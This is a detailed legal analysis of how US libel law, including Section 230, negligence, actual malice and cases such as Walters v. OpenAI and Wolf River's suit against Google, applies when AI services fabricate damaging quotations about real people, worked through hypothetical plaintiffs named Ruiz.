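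The case is harder if the words already existed somewhere. Suppose a satirical website had made up the Ruiz interview as a joke, and the AI answer repeated it word for word. The developer could then say, with some justification, that another provider supplied the information. Ruiz would have to argue that the answer dropped the context that marked the piece as satire, and that this materially contributed to the libel. Ruiz's argument seems the better one, since the words might not have been libellous on the original site. But the developer would still have an arguable defence, so Ruiz's lawyer has good reason to find out early whether someone else wrote the sentence first.

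### What the courts have ruled so far

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a libel that a chatbot composed. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters* on ordinary libel grounds, and Google's motion in *Starbuck* relied on publication, actual malice and damages. It may be significant that neither company relied on Section 230 in these motions, though both had every reason to raise it.

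The nearest rulings concern other uses of AI on social media. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), where a federal court in California held that a website keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate users' posts. The firm contrasts this with *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), which suggest that Section 230 might not cover AI tools that enhance or revise advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think that if other courts follow *Bouck*, platforms may lose protection for any advertising content their own tools produce. Ruiz would be in a stronger position than the claimants in the advertising cases, because an advertiser supplies a product and a message for the tool to work on, whereas no outsider supplied anything resembling Ruiz's confession.

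Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss, when judges must accept the claimant's version of the facts. Quinn Emanuel attributes this more to claimants framing their cases so that they don't depend on treating the service as a publisher than to a retreat by the courts. Libel claimants can't do that, because publication is part of the claim. Ruiz therefore has to persuade the court that the quotation was not information provided by "another" information content provider, as Section 230 requires for immunity.

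Section 230 also became a less useful defence in the western states on 10 August 2026, when the federal appeals court there ruled, in litigation against social media companies, that it is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. In Techdirt's *section 230*, Mike Masnick objects that the section's real benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. A developer that relies on Section 230 may now have to spend more time and money in court before learning whether it is protected.

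### The person who passes it on

Anyone who repeats a libel is liable as if they had published it first. Writing "according to ChatGPT" in front of the Ruiz quotation does not change this, although it may affect how many readers believe the quotation.

Section 230 may create an exception for people who repost a fabricated quotation online. It protects a "user" of an online service as well as a provider, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had posted someone else's article to internet newsgroups. A person who posts a screenshot of the AI answer about Ruiz could argue that the developer provided the content. Oddly, the reading of the statute that exposes the developer to liability would then protect the person who spread the quotation. A reporter who works the quotation into a story has a much weaker argument, because the story is at least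 partly the reporter's own creation. Section 230 does not cover printed books.

Several writers and news organisations have already published AI quotations by mistake:

- In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, because it contained quotations that an AI tool had generated and that Shambaugh had never said. The reporter responsible explained that he had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and had ended up with a paraphrase.
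- In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI by Steven Rosenbaum, contained made-up quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, puts the number that did not hold up at 26, including one from the journalist Kara Swisher. The book had more than 400 citations and had been through five editorial rounds.
- *The New York Times* itself printed a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI summary of his views, as Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list for the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, records.

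In all three cases the AI worked at least partly from real material. Rosenbaum says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing, and an altered quotation is probably harder for an editor to notice than an invented interview. The use of real material also affects the legal claim, because a libel suit would fail the material change test if the summary of Poilievre's views was accurate.

### When unchecked copying is negligent

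Now suppose a reporter on a regional newspaper is writing about hospital safety, asks the AI service for background and pastes the Ruiz quotation into the story. Ruiz the pharmacist must show that a reasonable reporter would have taken more care, which should not be difficult. The quotation is very serious, because in it a named professional admits to a failure that endangered patients. The AI's answer includes where the interview supposedly appeared, so one search of the local paper's archive would have exposed the problem, as would one call to Ruiz. The law firm Haynes Boone advises journalists to vet AI output as they would information from any other source, and a jury would probably treat that as the ordinary standard.

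The reporter might compare the AI service to a news agency, but the comparison is weak. Since *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (Florida, 1933), many states have excused newspapers that reprint a reputable agency's story without reason to doubt it. A newspaper can rely on an agency because the agency employs reporters and stands behind their work, whereas an AI developer tells users that its product makes mistakes.

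A more careful writer has a better defence. Rosenbaum describes more than 4,000 tracked changes and proofreaders who challenged citations, and says he and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source. A jury could find this process reasonable for most of a book and still find negligence in a single damaging quotation that nobody had compared with a recording or a printed original. The more harm a quotation would do if false, the less a thorough edit of the rest of the book helps the defence.

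Damages can be large even for an ordinary error. In August 2026 an Alabama jury ordered *The New York Times* to pay $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, over a story about a fatal shooting, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026).

### When it is reckless

Mayor Ruiz must prove more than carelessness. The governing case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read out a union member's sworn statements in a televised speech. The statements falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from a union leader. St. Amant had not checked them with anyone who might have known the facts. The Court held that this was not reckless. The test is whether the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth, not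 whether a prudent person would have investigated. The Court accepted that this rule could reward ignorance, but thought it was justified to protect discussion of public officials.

It also prevents defendants from winning just by testifying that they believed the story. A jury may disbelieve them if they made the story up, if it rested wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call, if it was so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated it, or if there were obvious reasons to doubt the informant.

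In *Levesque v. Doocy* (2009), the federal appeals court in Boston applied the actual malice standard to invented quotations. A pupil in Lewiston, Maine, had left a bag of ham on a lunch table where Somali Muslim children were sitting. An internet writer added absurd quotations attributed to the school superintendent, Leon Levesque, to real news coverage of the incident, including one about teaching children that ham is not a toy. The hosts of the television show *Fox & Friends* took the piece for genuine news and mocked Levesque on air. The court treated him as a public official and ruled against him because genuine reports confirmed that the incident had happened, the hosts appeared to have believed the quotations, and failing to check them further did not amount to actual malice.

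A reporter who copies the words attributed to Mayor Ruiz looks much like those hosts. The reporter may even have the stronger defence, since the Ruiz quotation is plausible and the Lewiston quotations were ridiculous. The mayor would answer that everyone in journalism now knows that AI systems invent quotations, so any AI answer comes with an obvious reason to doubt the informant. This argument has some force, because a chatbot's unsourced quotation resembles an anonymous telephone call in that nobody vouches for it.

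But general knowledge of AI errors probably does not make unchecked use reckless by itself. *St. Amant* requires doubt about the statement at issue, and courts do not infer that a reporter doubted a particular story just because reporters know that press officers mislead, witnesses misremember and other newspapers make mistakes. General knowledge of AI errors does make it easier for a jury to disbelieve a reporter who claims to have had no doubts, particularly alongside more specific evidence. The reporter may have clicked the link and found it dead, or searched the archive and found no interview, and used the quotation anyway. The reporter's chat history may contain the question "did the mayor really say this?" An earlier correction for the same mistake would also help the mayor. Breaking a newsroom's AI policy, as a writer for the Australian site Crikey did by using ChatGPT in editing,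 is better evidence of negligence than of doubt.

Both sides could use the facts in Rosenbaum's account. A public-figure claimant would argue that the author knew his tools made things up because he had already found false links and quotations without sources. The author would argue that he believed the remaining quotations were sound because he had caught those errors. Under *St. Amant*'s test, the author has the better argument, though an author who made the same mistake in a second book would not.

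Lower courts do not always distinguish so sharply between carelessness and recklessness. In *Ronald Austin v. Angela Kay Plese* (Tennessee Courts), a woman wrote on Facebook that a neighbour had a conviction for deadly conduct with a gun. The neighbour had pleaded guilty to an offence called "deadly conduct" in a plea deal over a drink-driving case, and there was no gun. Day on Torts, a Tennessee law blog, reports that the appeals court found the post had a "slapdash and flimsy basis" and showed reckless disregard for the truth. Someone who turned an AI answer about Ruiz into a Facebook post could expect a claimant to cite that language. A court may soon have to deal with AI material directly in a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case, which *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) presents as a test for AI-generated content.

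### Whether the reporter's mistake relieves the developer

If Ruiz sues everyone involved, the developer will say that the real cause of the harm is a professional who printed the quotation without checking it. The first publication was still complete when the answer reached the reporter, but it did little damage because only one stranger read it. Nearly all the harm comes from the newspaper story, and American courts disagree about whether the first publisher must pay for harm caused by a second one.

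Under the *Restatement*, the first publisher is responsible for repetition that it could reasonably have expected. Developers sell these products for research and drafting, and some have contracts with news organisations, so they can reasonably expect that a reporter may copy an answer. A warning to check the output does not show that the developer expected every user to do so. New York takes a narrower view. In *Geraci v. Probst* (2010), its highest court held that a man who had sent an accusing letter to a fire district was not responsible for a newspaper's later report of the accusation, because he had no part in the decision to print it. A developer sued in New York would have a good chance of limiting its liability to the answer it gave the reporter.

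If the developer remains liable, the reporter's carelessness may still reduce what the developer pays. Many states let a jury divide responsibility for negligence between defendants by percentage, and a reporter who ignored an on-screen warning could end up with the larger share. The developer might also try to recover its losses from the reporter under its terms of use. That dispute would not involve Ruiz, who never agreed to the terms.

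Actual malice does not transfer in this way, so the mayor has to prove it separately against each defendant. The mayor could win against a reporter who doubted the quotation but lose against a developer whose staff never saw it. The reporter may therefore be the better person to sue, because a court can examine what the reporter was thinking, and a chat log may have recorded it.

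## Proving negligence

As a private claimant, Ruiz the pharmacist has to show only carelessness in most states. A jury can find that without a chat log or other evidence of what anyone at the developer believed. Ruiz must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it left out a precaution a reasonable company would have taken, and that harm resulted. The evidence must show that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard than the "convincing clarity" the mayor needs under *Sullivan*.

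Duty is the easiest element of negligence to prove. Anyone who publishes a statement about a named person owes that person a duty to take reasonable care that it is true. Once a court treats the AI's answer as a publication, the developer cannot argue that it owed care only to the user who asked the question.

Some states require more than negligence when the subject is of public concern, such as medication errors at a hospital. In *Chapadeau v. Utica Observer-Dispatch* (1975), New York's highest court held that a private person suing over such a story must show gross irresponsibility, and since 2020 a New York statute has required actual malice for many of these claims. Courts in Indiana and Colorado also require actual malice on matters of public concern. A lawyer who could choose where to file Ruiz's suit would avoid all three states.

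### Which company counts as careful

Jurors decide whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with that of a careful one. Under the ordinary-person standard, they ask what a prudent person would have done before making the statement. Under the professional-publisher standard, they compare the defendant with others in its trade, and the claimant usually needs an expert to describe the trade's practices. The *Restatement* favours the professional comparison for news organisations, but does not treat a trade's customs as controlling. In *Troman v. Wood* (1975), a case about a newspaper that printed a photograph of a woman's house with a story about a youth gang, the Illinois Supreme Court declined to measure negligence by journalistic custom. The court feared that in a town with only one newspaper, that newspaper would set its own standard.

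The ordinary-person standard suits Ruiz better. A juror can see without an expert that somebody should have checked whether the interview existed before presenting a pharmacist's confession as fact. Under the professional standard, Ruiz first has to establish which profession the developer belongs to.

If the developer is compared with a newspaper, Ruiz should win easily, because no respectable newspaper prints an interview that no reporter conducted. But a newspaper prints perhaps a hundred stories a day and can call the people in them, while an AI service may give millions of answers. The developer would naturally prefer a comparison with software companies, which routinely ship products with known faults and repair them later. A jury that accepted this comparison might find nothing unusual in what happened to Ruiz.

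Credit reporting may be the most useful comparison, although no court seems to have adopted it for AI. Credit bureaus, like AI developers, produce enormous numbers of statements about named people that no employee reads first. Federal law requires the bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure the greatest possible accuracy, but not to guarantee every entry. A court applying that approach to an AI developer would focus on the system for catching errors, where the developer makes most of its choices.

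### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In *Walters*, decided on 19 May 2025, a Georgia trial court treated AI developers as the relevant profession when judging negligence. It is the only American court to have ruled on an AI developer's negligence in a libel case after hearing evidence.

Frederick Riehl wrote for AmmoLand.com, a gun website, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He was researching a lawsuit in which the foundation accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it for its politics. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* describes how he used ChatGPT. Riehl already had a press release and a copy of the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the same document and got a message that it had no internet connection and could not retrieve documents. After several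 more attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary of a nonexistent lawsuit in which Mark Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, was accused of embezzlement.

Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was one of the foundation's media spokespeople. But he was not a party to the lawsuit, as Haynes Boone notes, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl found the story suspicious and established within about 90 minutes that it was false.

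OpenAI won summary judgment on three grounds, each of which would have been enough by itself.

The judge held first that the output did not state facts. Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing actual facts about the claimant, and the judge considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional responses" before and had read OpenAI's general warnings about mistakes. In the same conversation, he had received messages that ChatGPT had no internet access and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, which was before the lawsuit. The judge reasoned that a reader who knew all this would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

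The judge found no fault. Walters offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would follow, or that OpenAI had failed to follow them. OpenAI's expert, Dr. White, testified that the company led the industry in reducing this kind of mistake, and Walters did not rebut the testimony. Walters argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would produce fabrications. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a company operating a language model would be liable for every error no matter how careful it was. The judge also held that Walters was a public figure who had to prove actual malice and that, having failed to show even negligence, he had not shown actual malice.

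Finally, Walters had no damages. A Georgia court can normally presume harm from an accusation of crime, but Walters had conceded at his deposition that he suffered none, and the judge held that this rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires first.

### How far the ruling reaches

Other courts do not have to follow a Georgia trial judge's decision, and one has already declined to in a case at an earlier stage. In *Starbuck*, Google relied on *Walters* to argue that no reasonable reader could have believed its AI's accusations. Adams answered that the Georgia judge had reached that conclusion only after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, and that a complaint does not need such detail.

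Riehl was also unusually hard to deceive because he knew the foundation from the inside and had the real complaint. Someone who asks an AI search service about the local hospital probably knows nothing about Ruiz and has no document to compare with the answer. The Georgia judge framed the ruling around a reader like Riehl, so it gives OpenAI much less help when the reader lacks his knowledge and documents. Writing on the British media-law blog Inforrm, the lawyer Nataly Tedone finds the outcome hard to dispute on its facts, but expects the real test to come from cases with more reliance on the output, wider circulation and worse consequences.

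The reasoning about strict liability is harder for Ruiz to overcome, and it is sound within limits. *Gertz* forbids liability without fault, and a rule that punished every developer for launching a fallible product would come close to that. Walters, however, challenged only the launch. A drug company is not negligent merely for selling a medicine with known side effects, but it may well be negligent if it skips a cheap purity test. Ruiz's lawyer should therefore accept that the developer may offer the product, identify one specific check that it left out, and call an expert who can say what the check costs and how much it catches.

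### When the industry sets its own standard

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Walters should never have brought the case, but in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* he is uneasy about how much weight the judge gave to industry practice. He argues that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the standard the judge held it to, and that a smaller company without OpenAI's resources might not meet it. He also expects long and costly disputes over which industry is relevant, what its standards are, and whether a defendant should have adopted a newer technique that works better than the prevailing ones.

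Goldman's first worry is the one the Illinois court raised with its one-newspaper town, and negligence law has a well-known answer to it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather reports, but few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tug owners responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

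A jury can find an entire industry careless. This rule would not have helped Walters, who identified no safeguard that the industry had neglected, but it matters a great deal for Ruiz. If every major developer shows quotations without comparing them with a source, the developer can defend this as normal practice, but a jury may still find it negligent. Ruiz would have a stronger case if a competitor already makes the comparison, or if the developer makes it in a product for law firms but not in its public one.

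Goldman's second worry, about cost, has no such answer. Ruiz would have to pay for expert evidence on all these points, and a hospital pharmacist may not have the money. This expense is probably the main reason a claim with good prospects might never reach trial.

### What a warning can do

The Georgia judge considered OpenAI's product warnings in deciding whether a reasonable reader would take the output as a statement of fact, and also treated them as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. A warning can help a developer on one of these issues and not the other.

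James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. He says they described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company argues that ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact, given the disclaimers that go with them. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the judge considered it disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

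Google had the same difficulty in Delaware. It asked the court in *Starbuck* to accept the contents of its disclaimers without evidence. Adams refused because nothing before the court established what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were or whether the people who looked up Starbuck had seen them. A developer will therefore find it hard to end a case early by relying on its warning, since the proof usually comes later. It should keep a record of exactly what each user saw.

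Even if the developer can prove that its service displayed "AI may include mistakes" beneath the Ruiz answer, that warning is weaker than the one OpenAI had. Riehl's conversation included a message that ChatGPT could not open the document he wanted summarised, which gave him a reason to distrust that particular answer. The Ruiz answer names the newspaper and comes from a service that does search the web. Keene makes a similar complaint about a Google summary that ended its account of his life sentence with "according to Wikipedia", although he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A named source suggests that the answer has already been checked, and a general warning does not identify which sentence to doubt.

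Developers have a good argument that most people now know AI systems make mistakes, and that a user about to act on a serious accusation has every reason to follow the link. But that knowledge may not make readers disbelieve a specific quotation. Tedone points out that people will check less as they come to trust these systems more, regardless of disclaimers. Developers also encourage that trust, and jurors may dislike hearing a company's lawyers argue that no sensible person believes its product. Goldman observes that this type of lawsuit would be over if disclaimers were always enough.

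A warning has a different weakness as evidence of care, because it goes to the user and Ruiz, the person it needs to protect, never sees it. It helps Ruiz only if it makes users check, and a developer usually has the data to know how often they do. If the data show that hardly anyone opens the cited article, the warning was a poor precaution and the company knew it. A warning also amounts to an admission that the developer foresaw false output. A jury may still count it in the company's favour, as the Georgia judge did, but probably less so if a cheap technical check was available and nobody switched it on.

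### How often quotations go wrong

Ruiz must also show that the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm. In a BBC study published in February 2025, journalists assessed four AI assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. The assistants had access to the BBC's website, but 13% of the quotations they drew from BBC articles were either altered or absent from the article cited. The larger EBU study later that year found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers.

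Zhang and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested on medical guidelines copied far more accurately. But an open web search is harder because the interview a user asks about may not exist.

A developer can fairly object that the broadcasters' figures come from other people's questions and that better models have since replaced the ones tested. Most altered quotations are also harmless, like the Trudeau remark, and would fail the material change test. A jury therefore cannot use the studies to determine how likely a damaging fabrication was on the day somebody asked about the hospital. But the studies do show that by early 2025 anyone in the business could have known that AI assistants put false words in quotation marks and credit them to real sources, which should be enough for negligence.

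The medical test also helps Ruiz because an ordinary program caught the mismatches, so the precaution already exists.

### Is the check worth its cost?

A precaution can exist and still be too expensive for its benefit. Judge Hand supplied the usual way of arguing about this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), where a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of keeping someone aboard with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

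B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. When a precaution stops only some accidents, the right-hand side should include only the losses it would prevent.

Suppose an AI search service gives 10 million answers, and 1 in 100,000 contains a damaging invented quotation that costs its victim $20,000 on average. Suppose also that a program for checking quotations costs one cent an answer and stops 90% of these quotations. These numbers are hypothetical.

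Without the check, 100 damaging fabricated quotations cost their victims a total of $2 million. Running the check on every answer costs $100,000 and prevents 90 of them, which saves $1.8 million. The saving is 18 times the cost, so on these numbers the developer was careless not to run the check.

The result depends heavily on the error rate. The check stops paying for itself when its cost per answer equals the loss it prevents per answer:

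0.01 = 0.9 × p × 20,000

This gives p = 0.01 ÷ 18,000, or 1 harmful invention in 1.8 million answers.

| Harmful inventions | Losses prevented in 10 million answers | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,800,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1.8 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $18,000 | $100,000 |

Whether 1 in 100,000 is realistic depends on how often models get quotations wrong. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 quotes a named person and that 13% of those quotations are wrong, the rate the BBC found. Then 100,000 answers would contain 130 wrong quotations, and the assumed rate would require only one of them to be seriously damaging. If better models get only 1% of quotations wrong, one in ten wrong quotations would have to be seriously damaging, which looks too high. A rate of one in a million might be fairer for such a model,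 and the check would still save more than it costs, though less than twice as much.

The developer will probably dispute the $20,000 average loss. If a single stranger reads the Ruiz answer and forgets it, the loss may be close to nothing. If one answer in 100,000 contains an invented quotation, the check is worthwhile only if the average loss is above about $1,100. But a few victims may lose enormous sums, which could raise the average far above $20,000.

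Ruiz's lawyer can dispute the cost of checking, because the developer need not check answers that quote nobody. If only 1 answer in 20 quotes a named person, and finding those answers costs almost nothing, the cost of checking falls to $5,000 and the break-even rate to 1 in 36 million.

The calculation should also include the check's mistakes. The check might remove genuine quotations because the source is behind a paywall or has since been reworded, and users would lose accurate information about hospitals. At the original rate, the check has a net benefit of 17 cents an answer. If it wrongly removed a quotation from 1 answer in 100, each removal would have to cost users more than $17 for the check to do more harm than good. That seems unlikely for most questions, but courts take the loss of true speech seriously in libel cases, and no formula can reliably measure that loss in dollars.

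Judges seldom read Hand's formula to a jury, which usually hears only about "reasonable care". The formula is still the clearest way for an expert to explain why a missing precaution mattered, and Walters had no such evidence. Ruiz can only guess the probability of harm (P) and the burden of a check (B), but the developer probably knows the real values. Ruiz should therefore ask the developer for its internal tests of quotation accuracy, its estimates of what a check would cost, and any record of a decision to leave the check off.

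Ruiz must then show that the missing check would have caught this quotation, because a check that stops 90% of fabricated quotations would still have let 10 of the 100 through. The facts favour Ruiz here, since the answer named the newspaper, the paper's archive held no such interview, and a program that searched the archive for the sentence would have found nothing.

### A claimant with lost business

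The closest thing to a full test of negligence against an AI developer is a suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that the company had settled. No government had ever sued it. The company filed its complaint in state court on 11 March 2025 and alleges that Google's AI Overview cited many sources for the accusation, none of which contained it.

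Wolf River has most of what Walters lacked. It appears to be a private figure and alleges specific losses, which is why The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) rates its case considerably stronger than earlier ones. The complaint alleges that one customer asked about the reported lawsuit on 5 March 2025, then cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had explained that the report was false.

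That customer may help Wolf River's case more than the $150,000 does. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have believed ChatGPT, and Riehl himself did not. Google would have to explain why a real buyer still believed, or at least feared, the accusation after Wolf River's chief executive had denied it. If none of the cited pages mentioned a lawsuit, Wolf River can also argue that Google could have taken the precaution of checking its output against those pages, which its system had available.

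Google failed to keep the case in federal court because it acted too late after learning how much Wolf River was claiming. A company sued in another state can often move a large case to federal court, where many corporate defendants expect better treatment, but it must do so within 30 days of receiving papers that show the case qualifies. Wolf River served its complaint on 14 March 2025 with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In June it raised its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million, and Google filed to move the case six days later. On 9 January 2026 the federal judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the 30 days had begun with the March letter, and sent the case back to Minnesota's courts without addressing negligence.

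Wolf River must still prove that the AI Overview caused its losses, and $210 million is a lot to attribute to one false summary, since customers cancel solar contracts for many reasons. The company will need more customers like the one in March, with dates that match what Google was showing at the time.

Wolf River's letter also claimed presumed damages, which may be hard to get. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting agency mistakenly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the contractor presumed damages without proof of actual malice, but only because the confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern. A state lawsuit over the deception of homeowners probably is a matter of public concern, and so are medication errors. Wolf River and Ruiz would therefore both need evidence of real injury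 unless they can prove actual malice.

As a salaried pharmacist, Ruiz has no cancelled contracts to show and would have to rely on the less tangible injuries that *Gertz* recognises, supported by witnesses or medical records. The best evidence would be a letter from the hospital suspending Ruiz and giving the quotation as the reason.

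## Proving actual malice when nobody meant to lie

Mayor Ruiz cannot win by proving that the developer left out an easy check, because actual malice requires that someone knew or seriously suspected the quotation was false.

The standard is unlikely to relax soon. In mid-2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal in his libel suit against CNN. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *actual malice*, describes the appeal as part of a campaign to dismantle the *Sullivan* rule. The rule remains in force, though Justice Thomas wrote separately to repeat his objections to it.

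### When inventing the story proved the lie

Press cases show that the mayor would have little trouble proving actual malice against a human author. In *Carson v. Allied News Co.* (1976), a tabloid reported that the television host Johnny Carson was moving his show to California to be near the woman who had broken up his marriage. The writer worked from newspaper reports and imagined the rest. A federal appeals court reversed a ruling for the publisher, reasoning that people who fabricate facts necessarily doubt their truth.

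An employer can be liable for a falsehood that an employee invents in the course of their work, even if the employer doesn't know of it. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974), a reporter for the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* visited the family of a man who had died in a bridge collapse. The widow, Margaret Cantrell, was out, but the article described her expression and attributed to her a remark about refusing money from people in the town. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could find a knowing falsehood, since the reporter must have known that he had not seen her on that visit. The newspaper was liable too, although no evidence showed that its editors knew.

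*Eastwood v. National Enquirer* (1997) comes closer to the AI cases because the magazine had bought its interview with Clint Eastwood from a freelance writer. The federal appeals court found actual malice because the editors deliberately created the false impression that Eastwood had spoken to the *Enquirer*. They knew he had not, yet they labelled the piece an "exclusive interview" and added details suggesting he had. The court did not rest its decision on whether they knew the freelancer had made the interview up. The false impression harmed Eastwood because fans might think him a hypocrite for talking to a tabloid.

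A mayor's lawyer could try the same argument on a developer's page design. Suppose the service displays model-written sentences in a box headed "Verified quotes", and the designer knows that nothing verifies them. The designer has then knowingly misled readers about where the words came from. But the label misleads readers about the developer's procedures, while the words in the box damage the mayor. In *Eastwood*, by contrast, the impression the editors created was itself the injury. The design would probably be good supporting evidence but not enough by itself to prove actual malice.

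### Nobody to question

The inference in *Carson* depends on an author who knows that the story is made up. When a model invents the story, the claimant has to show that a person had that knowledge. Adams, the Delaware judge in *Starbuck*, restates the rule from *Sullivan* that a claimant suing an organisation must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

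*Dongguk University v. Yale University* (2013), which Adams cites, shows how strict the actual malice standard can be. A Yale official had mistakenly signed a fax confirming that a Korean professor's forged doctorate was genuine. When the forgery became a scandal, Yale staff told reporters that Yale had sent no such confirmation, though Yale's own files contradicted them. The federal appeals court in New York still ruled for Yale because Dongguk could not show that the particular people who made the statements knew they were false at the time.

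A developer's knowledge is at least as scattered among its employees. A researcher may know how often the model invents quotations, while a support agent has read the mayor's complaint and a product manager decides what the service displays. The mayor cannot prove actual malice by combining what each of them knew.

Eugene Volokh thinks a developer would not be liable for its model's false statements in the way that the employer in *Cantrell* was liable for its reporter's lie. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), he explains that the knowledge or recklessness must be Google's own and not the AI's. An employer is liable for an employee's lie because the employee is a person who can know that a statement is false, and no American court appears to have treated a model as such a person.

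Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists, among the arguments open to developers, that hallucinations involve no human choice and so can never amount to actual malice. That fairly describes how a single sentence is produced. But people decide to launch the service, to leave a safeguard switched off, and to keep the service running after a complaint. Claimants' theories differ on whether one of those decisions can establish the state of mind that actual malice requires.

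### Knowing that some quotations will be false

The simplest theory is that a developer who releases a model knowing it invents quotations recklessly disregards the truth of each one. Walters argued this against OpenAI and lost. The Georgia court, as quoted by Adams, found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this output "would probably be false".

In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court described the required state of mind as a high degree of awareness that a statement is probably false. Knowing a service's overall error rate seldom makes anyone aware that a particular quotation is probably false. If 8% of the service's quotations are wrong, a developer who knows only that rate should expect any given quotation to be right.

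The position changes if the developer can sort good quotations from bad. Suppose it runs a program that looks for each quotation in the cited source, with these hypothetical results for 1,000 quotations:

| Result of the check | Quotations | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the source | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Not found | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% |

The 30 genuine quotations among the 100 not found might come from paywalled pages, for instance. A manager who has seen this table and decides to display all 1,000 in quotation marks knows that each of those 100 is more likely false than true. If Mayor Ruiz's alleged quotation were among them, the mayor could say that someone did have a way of knowing.

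The developer would answer that the manager never saw the sentence and so had no belief about Mayor Ruiz, while *St. Amant* requires serious doubts about the publication in dispute. That objection may well succeed. Yet an editor who ordered staff to print every letter marked "probably forged" without reading any of them would struggle to claim good faith about the one that turned out to be forged. The two situations appear to differ only in scale, and no court seems to have ruled on the table or anything like it.

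Awkwardly, the theory also applies most strongly to a developer that built a checker and ignored the result, but does not reach one that never built a checker.

### Choosing not to find out

The law offers a partial remedy against defendants who protect themselves by staying ignorant. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the plaintiff, Daniel Connaughton, had been running for municipal judge in Hamilton, Ohio. A week before the election, the local paper, which supported his opponent, printed a woman's claim that he had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for helping to expose corruption in the opponent's office.

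Connaughton and several other witnesses denied the story. The sister had been present and could have settled it, but no reporter interviewed her. Connaughton had also given the paper, at its request, a tape of the sisters being questioned, and nobody there listened to it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict for Connaughton. The Court repeated that failing to investigate doesn't by itself prove actual malice, but said that "the purposeful avoidance of the truth is in a different category".

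Most of developers' omissions are failures to investigate, which do not by themselves prove actual malice. Deciding that a quotation checker costs too much is one example. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if engineers had proposed measuring how often the service invents quotations and a manager had stopped them because the results might come out in a lawsuit.

Even then, the manager would have avoided the truth about quotations in general, whereas the Ohio paper avoided the truth about Connaughton after people had given it reasons to doubt this particular story and offered a way to check it. *Harte-Hanks* therefore fits best after a complaint. If Mayor Ruiz sends the developer a letter from the local paper's editor confirming that no interview took place, and nobody opens it, the letter is comparable to the tape that the Ohio paper didn't listen to.

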